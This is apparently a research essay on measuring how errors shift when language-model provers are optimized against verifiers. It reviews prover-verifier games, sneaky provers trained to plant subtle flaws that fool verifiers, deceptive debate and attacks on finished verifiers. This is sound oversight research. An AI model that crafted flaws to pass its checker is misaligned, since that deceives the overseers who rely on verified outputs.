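Computing a filtered baseline requires the share and miss rate of each error type. Yang and colleagues published both for their ProofVerifier. They sorted the 97 flawed proofs in their test set into three types and measured how often the 8-billion-parameter verifier rejected each type before and after training. The miss rates below are 100% minus the rejection rates. The last column applies the formula from the previous section to the trained verifier.

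| Error type | Share of flawed proofs | Miss rate, untrained | Miss rate, trained | Filtered baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15.5% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 14% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 57.3% | 43.2% | 57% |
| Invented results | 27.8% | 58.7% | 44.4% | 29% |

For unjustified assumptions, the share times the miss rate is 0.155 × 0.383 = 0.059. The products for the other two types are 0.245 and 0.123. The three add up to 0.428, and unjustified assumptions make up about 14% of that total (0.059/0.428).

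Filtering hardly changes this mix because the three miss rates are close together. The effect was large in the previous section's worked examples because they assumed miss rates of 10% and 50%. If a prover trained against ProofVerifier ended up with invented results in half of its accepted errors, filtering the mistakes in this table could not explain that share.

Training cut the verifier's miss rates by 8 to 14 points without making it harsher overall. The table and the accuracy on all 238 test proofs together imply that the verifier wrongly rejected about 10% of correct proofs both before and after training.

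Only 15 of the 97 proofs contain unjustified assumptions, so the 95% margin on their miss rate could be as wide as 25 points either way. Across that range, the baseline share goes from 5% to 21%. The test set has only 51 questions, so several proofs may fail at the same difficult point, which would increase the uncertainty. Some of the proofs came from asking a model to fill gaps in a reference solution, so the mix of error types partly reflects the choice of prompts.

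The table also cannot give the share of uncatalogued errors, which matter most here, because it has no "other" category. Yang and colleagues chose its three types because those errors recurred when people read the proofs. They meant the table as a rough diagnostic, and it serves that purpose. It shows that a filtered baseline is easy to compute once somebody has measured the shares and the miss rates.

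### Why the verdict alone is not enough

Most studies of verifiers record only whether the verdict was right. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must also annotate what is wrong with a flawed solution. They built five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts annotated the errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban.

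Part of their argument concerns debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. If judges become less accurate as the questions get harder, the reason may be that hard material is harder to assess, or that debaters on both sides have started to use misleading arguments. Accuracy falls in either case, so a researcher has to examine the flaws to tell which has happened. Recchia and colleagues raise the same issue for prover-verifier games, where people may find solutions harder to check because the helpful prover has begun to argue deceptively.

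The argument carries over to optimized errors, because a verifier's verdicts alone cannot show whether errors have shifted between types or within one.

A verifier can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. On graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as two other models, but was much worse at identifying the error. On *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 73.3 on flawed proofs when only the verdict counted, but 55.1 when its explanation also had to agree with the experts'. A table of detection rates by error type may therefore count errors that the verifier never identified. If the verifier rejected a mistranslation because of untidy notation, a prover could get the same mistranslation accepted by tidying the notation.

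Describing a flaw is harder than giving a verdict, even for experts. When expert programmers judged arguments about whether a piece of code worked, their individual verdicts matched the reference 92% of the time, but their explanations of what was wrong with the argument matched only 60% of the time. When an argument reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, their explanations matched only 26% of the time. It is therefore worth having several experts annotate each solution, especially when its answer is correct.

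The datasets cannot substitute for optimized errors. Some of the flaws arose naturally, while a model inserted others and experts revised them. Recchia and colleagues caution that these types of flaws may differ from those that deceptive models or models trained in debate produce.

### Three samples from the same problems

A sound comparison starts with a catalog that the researchers fix before they collect any errors. They then draw three samples:

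- **Honest mistakes:** all errors by the starting model, whether or not the verifier accepted them.
- **Accepted honest mistakes:** the starting model's errors that the verifier accepted.
- **Optimized errors:** the trained prover's errors that the same verifier accepted.

The proper control for optimized errors is the set of honest mistakes that the verifier accepted, whose mix is the filtered baseline. In the previous section's example, filtering alone raised the uncatalogued share from 10% to 36%. If 55% of the optimized errors are uncatalogued, something about the trained prover explains the other 19 points. Without the control, a researcher would attribute the full 45-point increase to training.

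The starting model should be the prover as it was just before it trained against the verifier. An unrelated model of similar strength may have trained against other graders, which could have influenced its mistakes.

The samples should also come from the same problems, in the same proportions, which may require sampling the starting model many times on the hard problems. If the starting model produces no accepted error on a problem, researchers should report the optimized error separately instead of matching it with an error from an easier problem.

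Matching also limits the damage from faulty problems. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, traced one apparent failure of reasoning to Bengali and Chinese translations that had lost a necessary clause, so the models were solving a different problem from the one the reference answer was for. Training a prover cannot remove such "errors", so they make up a growing share of its failures as it improves on everything else.

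Someone other than the verifier must establish that each solution is wrong, since the verifier accepted every solution in two of the samples. Coders, the people or models that assign the types, should then see the errors in mixed order without knowing where they came from. Otherwise, a coder who expects optimized errors to be unusual may classify them that way. Coders may still be able to tell the source, because training often changes the style and length of a prover's solutions. Rewriting all the solutions in one style would hide the source but could also fix or obscure an error.

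This design still does not separate the effects of ability and optimization, since the trained prover is usually better at mathematics. It would help to add a fourth sample from a prover trained on the same problems to about the same accuracy, but with rewards from another source, such as known final answers. If that prover's errors show the same 55% after passing through the verifier, the verifier's reward was not the cause.

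To test for a shift within a type, researchers can give accepted errors of that type from the starting model and the trained prover to a checker that wasn't used in training, such as a different verifier or people with ten minutes for each proof. If the checker catches a smaller share of the trained prover's errors, they have become harder to detect in general. If it catches both at the same rate, the trained prover may only have learned which errors the training verifier misses.

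### How many errors to collect

Suppose the accepted honest mistakes are 36% uncatalogued and the true share among optimized errors is 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With p₁ and p₂ for the two shares and p̄ for their average, the number of errors needed in each group is:

- n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

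The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here p̄ is 0.455, so the top of the fraction is about 3.85. The bottom is 0.19² = 0.0361, so n is 107. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more errors, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 46% from 36% takes 379 errors in each group.

The formula is for independent errors, but errors on the same problem tend to be alike. With m errors per problem and a correlation of r between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With four errors per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the required number would rise from 107 to about 203. Collecting one error from each of many problems is therefore better than collecting many errors from a few.

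Accepted honest mistakes also take a lot of work to find. Suppose half of the starting model's proofs are flawed, and the verifier accepts 15% of flawed proofs and 80% of correct ones, roughly the held-out rates of the *AdvancedMathBench* verifier. Out of 100 attempts, it would accept 7.5 flawed proofs and 40 correct ones. Collecting 107 accepted mistakes would then take about 1,430 attempts, and experts would have to read nearly 680 accepted proofs to find them. Yang and colleagues needed about 90 hours to label 864 proofs as correct or incorrect, with at least two annotators for each. At that pace, labeling 680 proofs would take about 70 hours, not including the time to sort the errors by type.

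A better verifier makes the control harder to collect. If it accepted only 5% of flawed proofs, the same sample would take about 4,280 attempts. This may be one reason so few studies include one.

### Where sorting goes wrong

The largest weakness of most catalogs is that their entries are too broad. An entry such as "logical gap" can cover almost any error, because nearly every flawed proof contains a step that does not follow. The models that labeled ProofVerifier's training data had a checklist with four headings: logical soundness, accurate calculation, completeness and notation. The first required every inference to be valid, so the sticker mistranslation counts as a catalogued error, as does any other mathematical mistake. The uncatalogued share is therefore close to zero whatever the prover does.

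A stricter rule would count an error as catalogued only if its entry specifies what a checker should compare or recompute, such as "redo each calculation" rather than "look for gaps". Researchers can also report narrow types within the broad ones, as *AdvancedMathBench* does with its ten subtypes. Readers could then see a shift from miscalculation to circular argument, even though both count as reasoning errors.

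Many solutions contain more than one error, so the order in which coders consider the types can determine which type they record. Beesetty had a model inspect 1,546 failures on school-level mathematics problems in 11 languages. One category covered solutions in which the solver identified an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the software assigned each failure to the first category that matched. Changing only the order of the tests moved the dropped-detail category's share from 26.4% to 76.4%.

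The overlap also ranged from 11% of failures for one model to 72% for another, and was generally higher for weaker models. In a comparison between a weaker starting model and a stronger trained prover, the order of the tests would therefore affect one sample more than the other.

The leftover category stayed at 8.5% in every order because it contained only failures without evidence of any listed type. Defining the uncatalogued share this way makes it independent of the order but probably too low, because a proof with a fatal uncatalogued flaw and a harmless arithmetic slip would count as catalogued. Coders can avoid this by classifying only the error that invalidates the proof. The experts who checked proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* already marked the first fatal error separately from errors that a small correction could fix.

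#### Models as coders

Sorting hundreds of errors is slow, so researchers often give the job to a language model. They usually check its labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Beesetty compared the model's labels with those of native speakers of the 11 languages. Kappa was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct and 0.09 on whether the failure belonged in the dropped-detail category.

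The instructions caused much of that disagreement, because the people had worked from a narrower definition with an example. When the same model received their instructions word for word, its kappa with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two groups of people. Other comparisons suggest that a well-instructed model can sort about as consistently as people, though people are not very consistent. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found a kappa of 0.54 between a model and human annotators and 0.47 between the annotators themselves. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used its 13 error types only for description, human annotators reached only 0.41.

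Inconsistent sorting increases the sample size needed. If coders classify 15% of uncatalogued errors as catalogued and 15% of catalogued errors as uncatalogued, true shares of 36% and 55% appear as about 40% and 54%. The required number of errors per group rises from 107 to about 220.

That calculation assumes that coders make the same mistakes in every sample, which is doubtful when the coder is a model. A coder that resembles the verifier may miss the same errors, and the optimized errors are by construction ones that the verifier accepted. The coder may therefore overlook the real flaw in such a proof and report a minor catalogued slip instead. This would make the measured uncatalogued share too low, probably most of all for the prover that had trained hardest. A high average kappa on honest mistakes would not rule out this bias.

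It is safer to have experts find and describe the flaw, then have a model match the description to a type. Models do this kind of matching well. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a model that compared verifiers' explanations with experts' notes agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also found that models described some errors correctly when given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, but missed them when given only the flawed one.

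A model should not classify its own errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors into scientific papers and then sorted their own insertions into six categories. The benchmark also dropped errors that a model had identified, which reduced some categories more than others, so its final mix of error types reflects that filtering.

#### Catalogs written after the errors

Some researchers write their catalog only after reading the errors. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) derives four patterns from failed proofs, including made-up citations and smuggled premises, and then studies two of them in eight new proofs. For *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), annotators refined their labels until new errors no longer required new labels, then grouped the results into seven categories. A human expert reference and two models later put 68% of a sample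 of 50 errors into the same category, which shows that a catalog made this way can be fairly reliable. Both approaches are reasonable for describing failures, but neither could have shown that errors moved outside the catalog, because the researchers built each catalog to fit the errors they found.

Building the types from honest mistakes alone can create the opposite bias, because the types will fit those mistakes closely and the optimized errors will look more novel than they are. Researchers can avoid this by writing the catalog from one part of the honest mistakes and comparing the optimized errors with the other part, so that neither sample in the comparison was used to write the catalog. To study what escapes a particular verifier, it is better to use the list that the verifier trained on or received in its instructions, and to write down the scope of each entry before sampling the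 trained prover. If coders then notice a new type, they can name it, but its errors still count as uncatalogued.

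## Legibility training: how the sneaky prover's flaws changed

The question of where optimized errors go comes from an experiment on legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier and a prover against each other in rounds, and found that the sneaky prover's flaws became subtler. According to OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), an exploit that worked in one round no longer convinced the verifier in the next, so the prover was "forced to explore different strategies in every round". A different strategy could mean a different type of error, or the same type made harder to detect.

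### How one round works

The problems are grade-school word problems with known answers, like the sticker problem. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems from ChatGPT to a standard collection, then trained the prover on half of the combined set and the verifier on the other half. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

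A program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one. A bad argument that reaches the right answer therefore counts as correct, so every sneaky error has to change the answer.

Each round starts with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem x, a correct one z⁺ and an incorrect one z⁻, and training minimizes the average of:

- −log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)) + λV(x, z)²

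Here V is the verifier's score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. (Kirchner and colleagues' printed formula for the loss omits the first minus sign, which is needed because the loss is minimized.) The first term is 0.05 if the correct solution scores 3 points higher, 0.69 if the two tie, and 3.05 if the correct one scores 3 points lower. The second term keeps the scores centered near zero. The loss doesn't identify which line is wrong or what kind of error it contains, so the verifier's catalog is implicit in its training solutions, and the verifier can use any feature that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

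The verifier trains on solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each. Round 0 has no earlier provers, so its incorrect solutions are all honest mistakes. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so in later rounds newer provers' errors replace some of those mistakes.

The prover trains next, with a helpful prompt half of the time and a sneaky prompt the other half. Under the sneaky prompt, it must introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer while keeping the explanation otherwise as coherent as possible. The prompt also includes a warning that the prover will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

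The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the batch average. In the sneaky role, the reward that Kirchner and colleagues found most effective is:

- V′ if the solution is incorrect and V′ is positive
- −V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is positive
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

The table applies this to the four solutions of the sticker problem, with assumed scores that average 1.

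| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised slip, b = 28 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, b = 24 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistranslation, b = 16 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Plain slip, b = 23 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The sneaky prover earns a positive reward only for the disguised slip. The correct solution is penalized less than either unconvincing error, so a sneaky prover that can't yet fool the verifier may do better by solving the problem. In later rounds of the main run, the sneaky prover took more training steps before its accuracy fell below 10%.

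Both models restart from the same initial weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. The round 3 sneaky prover therefore keeps nothing learned in round 2. Any difference between its errors and those of round 2 comes from training against a different verifier.

### A guarantee over provers

Kirchner and colleagues state their goal for a class H of provers and a verifier v whose scores run from 0 to 1. The verifier is *sound* if:

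- for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

A second property, *completeness*, requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and receive a score of 1.

Their Theorem 1 connects these properties to a game in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then responds as well as it can. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If H contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, the players are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold.

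At equilibrium the verifier is sound, meaning that it gives every incorrect solution a score of 0. A perfect verifier would have zero loss, so the verifier's loss at equilibrium is also zero. On each problem, the sneaky prover's solution must then be either incorrect with a score of 0 or correct with a score of 1. If the verifier gave a positive score to some other incorrect solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it on that problem alone, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

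This guarantee depends on what the provers in H can write and doesn't refer to types of error, whereas a catalog lists the types its writer had seen or thought of. A verifier that catches every false calculation and every contradiction covers both types in the two-entry list, but it would still accept b = 16. It is therefore unsound if any prover in H writes b = 16, and sound if none does.

Real training does not meet the theorem's conditions, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. Language models make up only a small part of all possible mappings, and a network can't easily change its answer to one problem without affecting others. Training also lowers the verifier's average loss without reaching zero. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes average loss from worst-case loss, and a verifier can have a low average loss while a prover still fools it on particular problems. The paper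 also shows that in the earlier game by Anil and colleagues that inspired this one, equilibria correspond to valid proofs only when the players' strategies are restricted.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two goals for verifiers that learn from labeled solutions. The weaker goal is to judge solutions reliably when they come from the same distribution as the training data. Such a verifier can become unreliable when a model rewrites each rejected step until the verifier accepts it, because the new attempts may come from a different distribution. The stronger goal is to accept no faulty solution at all on most problems. A verifier that has learned a catalog of past errors meets the weaker goal at best, and an optimized prover tests whether it meets the stronger one.

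Testing particular attacks does not establish soundness either. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet fooled Haiku in 12 of 198 runs when told only to give a wrong answer, and in 18 of 198 when also told that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defense. The difference could easily be due to chance. Sonnet had not been trained against Haiku, and the paper cautions that two strategies do not represent every prover that might adapt to the verifier.

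### What happened to the flaws

In early rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions often had several obvious mistakes and steps that did not follow. In later rounds, the flaws became more local and harder to notice. To measure this, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low.

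Suppose, for example, that sound portions get 0.9 and flawed ones 0.1. A ten-part solution with four flawed portions averages 0.58, and one with a single flawed portion averages 0.82, but the minimum is 0.1 in both cases. The pattern therefore fits a prover that makes fewer errors per solution without changing their type or difficulty. A prover could also raise the average by adding more correct explanation around the same flaw.

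The low minimum is mild evidence against a shift within a type. If the flaws had become much harder to detect, GPT-4 should have started to miss some, and the minimum should have risen. But GPT-4 was far stronger than the verifier, so a flaw could have become harder for the verifier to catch while staying easy for GPT-4 to catch.

People also judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, though their accuracy remained fairly high. This result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice could not, because it would have made them more accurate. The same people's accuracy did not change significantly on solutions from three rounds of a different training run, which counts slightly against fatigue. The main human study,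 with 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgments, did not include the sneaky prover's solutions.

Another training run rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, without assigning it a helpful or sneaky role or checking whether its answer was correct. Of these experiments, it is the closest to ordinary training against an imperfect verifier. In each round, the prover trained until its accuracy fell below 20%, and its wrong solutions then went into the next verifier's training data. The prover generally took longer to exploit the verifier in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues do not describe how its errors changed.

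#### Attacks on the finished verifiers

The sneaky and helpful provers shared weights during training, which might have slowed the sneaky one down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate sneaky provers against verifiers from five rounds. They used three rewards:

- the sneaky reward described above
- the verifier's score for incorrect solutions and a fixed penalty for correct ones
- the verifier's score alone

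The first two kinds of attack succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were incorrect and its incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third kind succeeded when accuracy fell below 20%.

Successful attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds. Two of the three attacks could exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. Among verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, only the one from round 0 was exploited within 8,000 steps.

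After one round of retraining on sneaky errors, the larger verifier withstood every attack that Kirchner and colleagues tried. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prover always finds another omission in the catalog. The verifier may have learned to catch types of error it had not seen, or the attacks may have needed more than 8,000 steps to succeed. Grade-school problems may also allow few types of error.

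A verifier may accept some errors even when an attack on it fails, because the attacker could have found several that scored highly and still fallen short on average. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in the class.

More verifier compute did not always help, since a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

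### Coding the published examples

Kirchner and colleagues do not count the flaws by type, but they show six incorrect solutions with high verifier scores, two in the main text and four in an appendix. One of the two in the main text contains the mistranslation mentioned earlier. OpenAI's announcement includes two sneaky answers to one problem, about the age of Shawna's father. The table classifies the four appendix solutions and the two answers from the announcement using the two-entry catalog from the sticker problem.

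| Problem | Round | What goes wrong | Catalog entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the third exam | 0 | 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33 | False calculation |
| Glasses of lemonade left | 1 | A digression on the word "lemonade" leads to an unsupported conclusion | None |
| Age of Shawna's father | 1 | 5 × 9 = 36 | False calculation |
| Cost of paint | 3 | 1150/400 = 3.25, so the solution buys 4 gallons instead of 3 | False calculation |
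| Trees for firewood | 3 | November has 11 days, 28 − 11 = 14 and 70/75 = 16.67 | False calculation, with other errors |
| Age of Shawna's father | 3 | Shawna's age is 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3 | None |

The two answers about Shawna's father seem to show a shift from one type of error to another. The round 1 answer uses the right method but gets a multiplication wrong. In round 3 every multiplication is correct, but the prover multiplies Aliya's age by 5, the ratio of the father's age to Shawna's, when Shawna is only 3 times as old as Aliya. A verifier that redoes each calculation would catch the first error but miss the second.

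The other four do not continue the pattern. Two of the three round 3 solutions still contain false calculations, although the verifier's training data included errors from earlier rounds by then. The lemonade solution, from round 1, already contains an error outside the two-entry list.

In the firewood problem, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree gives 75 logs. The period has 120 days, so he must cut down 120 × 5 / 75 = 8 trees. The prover gets the length of November wrong, subtracts one month from another to find the number of days, and then makes two false calculations. This late solution, from round 3, still has several plain mistakes, so the move toward a single subtle flaw was at most a tendency.

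The paint solution, from round 3, hints that errors of the same type became harder to check. Its one false calculation, the division 1150/400, is harder to check than 45 + 90 = 110 from round 0. But 28 − 11 = 14 is also from round 3, and it is as easy to check as anything in the earlier rounds.

These examples can show that false calculations still fooled the verifier in round 3, but not how common they were. Kirchner and colleagues chose them for display, and they come from different problems and points in training. Detecting even a 19-percentage-point change in the share of uncatalogued errors would require 107 errors per group, according to the earlier calculation.

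### Why a new exploit need not be a new type

A successful attack in round 3 shows that the prover can beat a verifier trained on errors from earlier rounds. The prover may have produced a new type of error or a harder example of an old one, but two features of the training allow other explanations.

The sneaky prover's style became harder to distinguish from the helpful prover's over the course of training. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which of the two had written a solution. It was right almost every time by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. Most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones incorrect, so a verifier could have scored well in the early rounds by recognizing the sneaky style, without finding any errors. The next round's sneaky prover could then succeed by making the same kind of error in the helpful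 prover's style. In that case, the counts of each error type would not change, and the errors would be no harder to find for someone who checked the mathematics.

With the second reward, which applies a fixed penalty to correct solutions, the two provers' styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed also fell between rounds 1 and 3, then rose again. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' hypothesis that a verifier gains little robustness from examples it can separate by surface features.

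Forgetting is another possibility. The verifier restarts each round, and newer errors replace some older ones in its training data. If too few examples of an old error remain, the verifier may start to accept it again. The prover could then cycle among a few types of error without leaving the catalog of all errors the verifiers had seen.

Researchers could test for forgetting by having each round's verifier score the sneaky solutions from all the other rounds. If the round 3 verifier accepted errors from round 0 that the round 1 verifier had rejected, the catalog would have lost entries. To test the effect of style, they could rewrite sneaky solutions in the helpful prover's style, keeping the errors, and see whether the scores rise.

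Retraining the verifier appears to make the sneaky prover's errors subtler. When *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) imitated the setup with a fixed verifier, 94.6% of the errors were explicit and easy to spot.

Any comparison would also need a control for the sneaky prompt. The prompt calls for a subtle flaw, so the starting model's sneaky errors may differ from its honest mistakes even before training. The control for round 3 is therefore the starting model's output under the sneaky prompt, filtered by the round 3 verifier. Each round needs its own control because the verifier changes. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment has no such control.

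### Separating the solver from the explanation

Legibility training made the helpful prover easier to check but less accurate than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. They trained a solver to answer correctly and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a weaker verifier can check.

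The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one, so it doesn't need to work out the correct answer to avoid it. Kim and Lee define soundness over every possible incorrect solution, without reference to a class of provers. They prove that equilibria of their game correspond to faithful translators for which completeness and soundness hold. Completeness here requires the verifier to accept the translator's correct solutions, but not all of its solutions, since a faithful translator must repeat the solver's mistakes.

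In practice, Kim and Lee penalize the faithful translator for being convincing when the solver's answer is wrong. The translator learns to make the solver's honest mistakes less convincing before the verifier sees them, so these mistakes are not a natural sample to compare with the sneaky errors.

Kim and Lee ran eight rounds on grade-school problems, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and had an accuracy of 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in round 2 than in round 1, as in the original experiment.

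They also reproduced the original game with these smaller models, and the resulting prover reached only 22.3% accuracy. They stopped in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores within its training limit. That agrees with the finding that verifiers become harder to fool, though the reproduction differed from the original in several ways, including giving the sneaky prover the correct answer and using a different loss for the verifier.

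Kim and Lee print the translator's outputs for one problem before training and after eight rounds, but they do not count errors by type. In the problem, a librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, so the correct total is 42 + 126 = 168.

Before training, the sneaky translator's solution works out 126, expresses doubt partway through, labels 168 the correct answer, and then adds 42 again to reach 210. It ends with a statement that the verifier will be convinced. After eight rounds, the solution calculates 42 and 126 correctly and gives 126 as the answer. The flaw is now an omission instead of a false total, and all the remaining calculations are correct. The two-entry catalog doesn't cover this flaw, because the solution answers a different question from the one in the problem.

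However, the flaw is not new to the model family. Before any training as a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat gave 126 as an honest mistake on the same problem. The omission therefore looks more like an existing error that training made more common, as filtering would, than one that training introduced. A researcher who compared only the two sneaky outputs would miss this. One problem is not enough to establish which happened, and the untrained solver's mistake may not have been in the verifier's training data.

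The faithful translator's output after eight rounds leaves out the same addition, calculating 42 and 126 and then giving 168. The correct and incorrect solutions therefore contain the same working and differ essentially in the final number, so a verifier has to do the addition itself to tell them apart. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns more generally that reasoning can be coherent at each step and still skip something that only a strong model can fill in. Kim and Lee observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

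### The same procedure on code

*Neural Interactive Proofs* applies a related procedure to programming. GPT-4o-mini planted a subtle bug in one of two solutions to each programming problem, typically by changing about seven characters. Test cases confirmed that the altered program failed. GPT-4o was then the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. In each of eight rounds, both models were retrained from scratch on the records of all earlier rounds, as in Kirchner and colleagues' design.

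The best versions of the game raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The experiment also measured how often a verifier misjudged the same program in all ten of its attempts, which is the kind of error that rewards a prover most. Most versions of the game made these errors less frequent, and a version with two provers reduced them most.

The prover in this experiment could change its argument about a program but not the bug. Training could therefore make a bug harder for the verifier to recognize, but could not change its type. The results are not broken down by type of bug, so they do not show which bugs the prover learned to defend.

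## Adversarial games that restrict or record error types

Self-Play Critic gives its error-writing model a fixed list of error types to choose from, so it shows how much a prover can gain when it is supposed to make only listed errors. The Hide and Seek Game has no such list, but it trains one model against different opponents and compares the resulting errors, which shows how the opponent affects the type of error.

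### Five types to choose from

In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against each other. One copy, the sneaky generator, rewrites a correct solution step to make it wrong. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, then writes a short analysis and a verdict.

The generator's instructions tell it to choose one of five types before it rewrites the step:

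| Type | Some of the examples in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Logical error | Systematic counting errors, incomplete lists of factors |
| Calculation error | Wrong simplifications or factorizations, substitution errors |
| Misunderstanding the conditions | Using an incomplete condition, misinterpreting what the problem requires |
| Incorrect rules, formulas or properties | Misidentified primes, misapplied properties of complex numbers |
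| Incorrect approach | An incomplete solution |

The list is broad enough to cover every wrong answer to the sticker problem. The plain slip and the disguised slip are calculation errors, and the mistranslation is a misinterpretation of the problem.

The critic never receives this list. It is told only to give an analysis and a verdict, so its catalog is implicit in the steps it trained on. But the generator and the critic both started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written steps that people marked as right or wrong. To prepare the generator's first training data, GPT-4 compared a correct step with an incorrect one that followed the same partial solution, chose one of the five types, and described how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. GPT-4 had no "other" option, so it put about 13,000 unintentional mistakes into the five types whether or not they fitted. Since the critic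 also learned from PRM800K's mistakes, the list is a fair but rough description of the critic's catalog.

### When a rewritten step counts as wrong

A rewritten step might still be correct. Chen and colleagues check this by measuring how the step affects the rest of the solution, rather than relying on a model's opinion. A solver model completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The rewrite counts as an error only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

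Few harmless rewrites should pass this test by chance. If the solver makes four attempts and each has a 75% chance of success, all four fail only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁴). A valid step could still pass if it led the solver into a dead end.

The test also discards some real errors, namely slips that the solver sometimes corrects and gaps in the argument that don't change the final answer. The game therefore provides little evidence about unjustified leaps to true conclusions, which can be serious flaws in a proof.

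The generator earns +1 if its rewrite passes the solver test and the critic accepts it, and −1 otherwise. The critic earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. In one variant, Chen and colleagues trained the generator only on rewrites that had passed the solver test, so it never learned from rewrites that failed to produce a real error. After one round, 12.1% of this generator's rewrites passed, compared with 25.4% for the standard version.

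### A higher win rate against one critic

In the first round, the initial generator played the initial critic, and both trained on the results. The new generator won only 13.2% of its games against the new critic. When Chen and colleagues trained a critic on those games, its accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly because of overfitting. For the second round, they therefore matched the new generator with the initial critic. They then trained the final generator and critic on the data from both rounds, starting from the initial models.

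No generator trained on the verdicts of a retrained critic, so the critic from round 1 can serve as a partly independent check on whether the generator's errors became harder to catch. The table's last two columns count only rewrites that passed the solver test, and the values come from Chen and colleagues' chart of the generators' performance.

| Generator | Rewrites that passed the solver test | Accepted by the initial critic | Accepted by the round 1 critic |
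|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| After round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Final | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

The initial critic's miss rate rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. The share of all rewrites that ruined the solution and that the initial critic missed (the product of the first two columns) rose from 4.4% to 10.2%.

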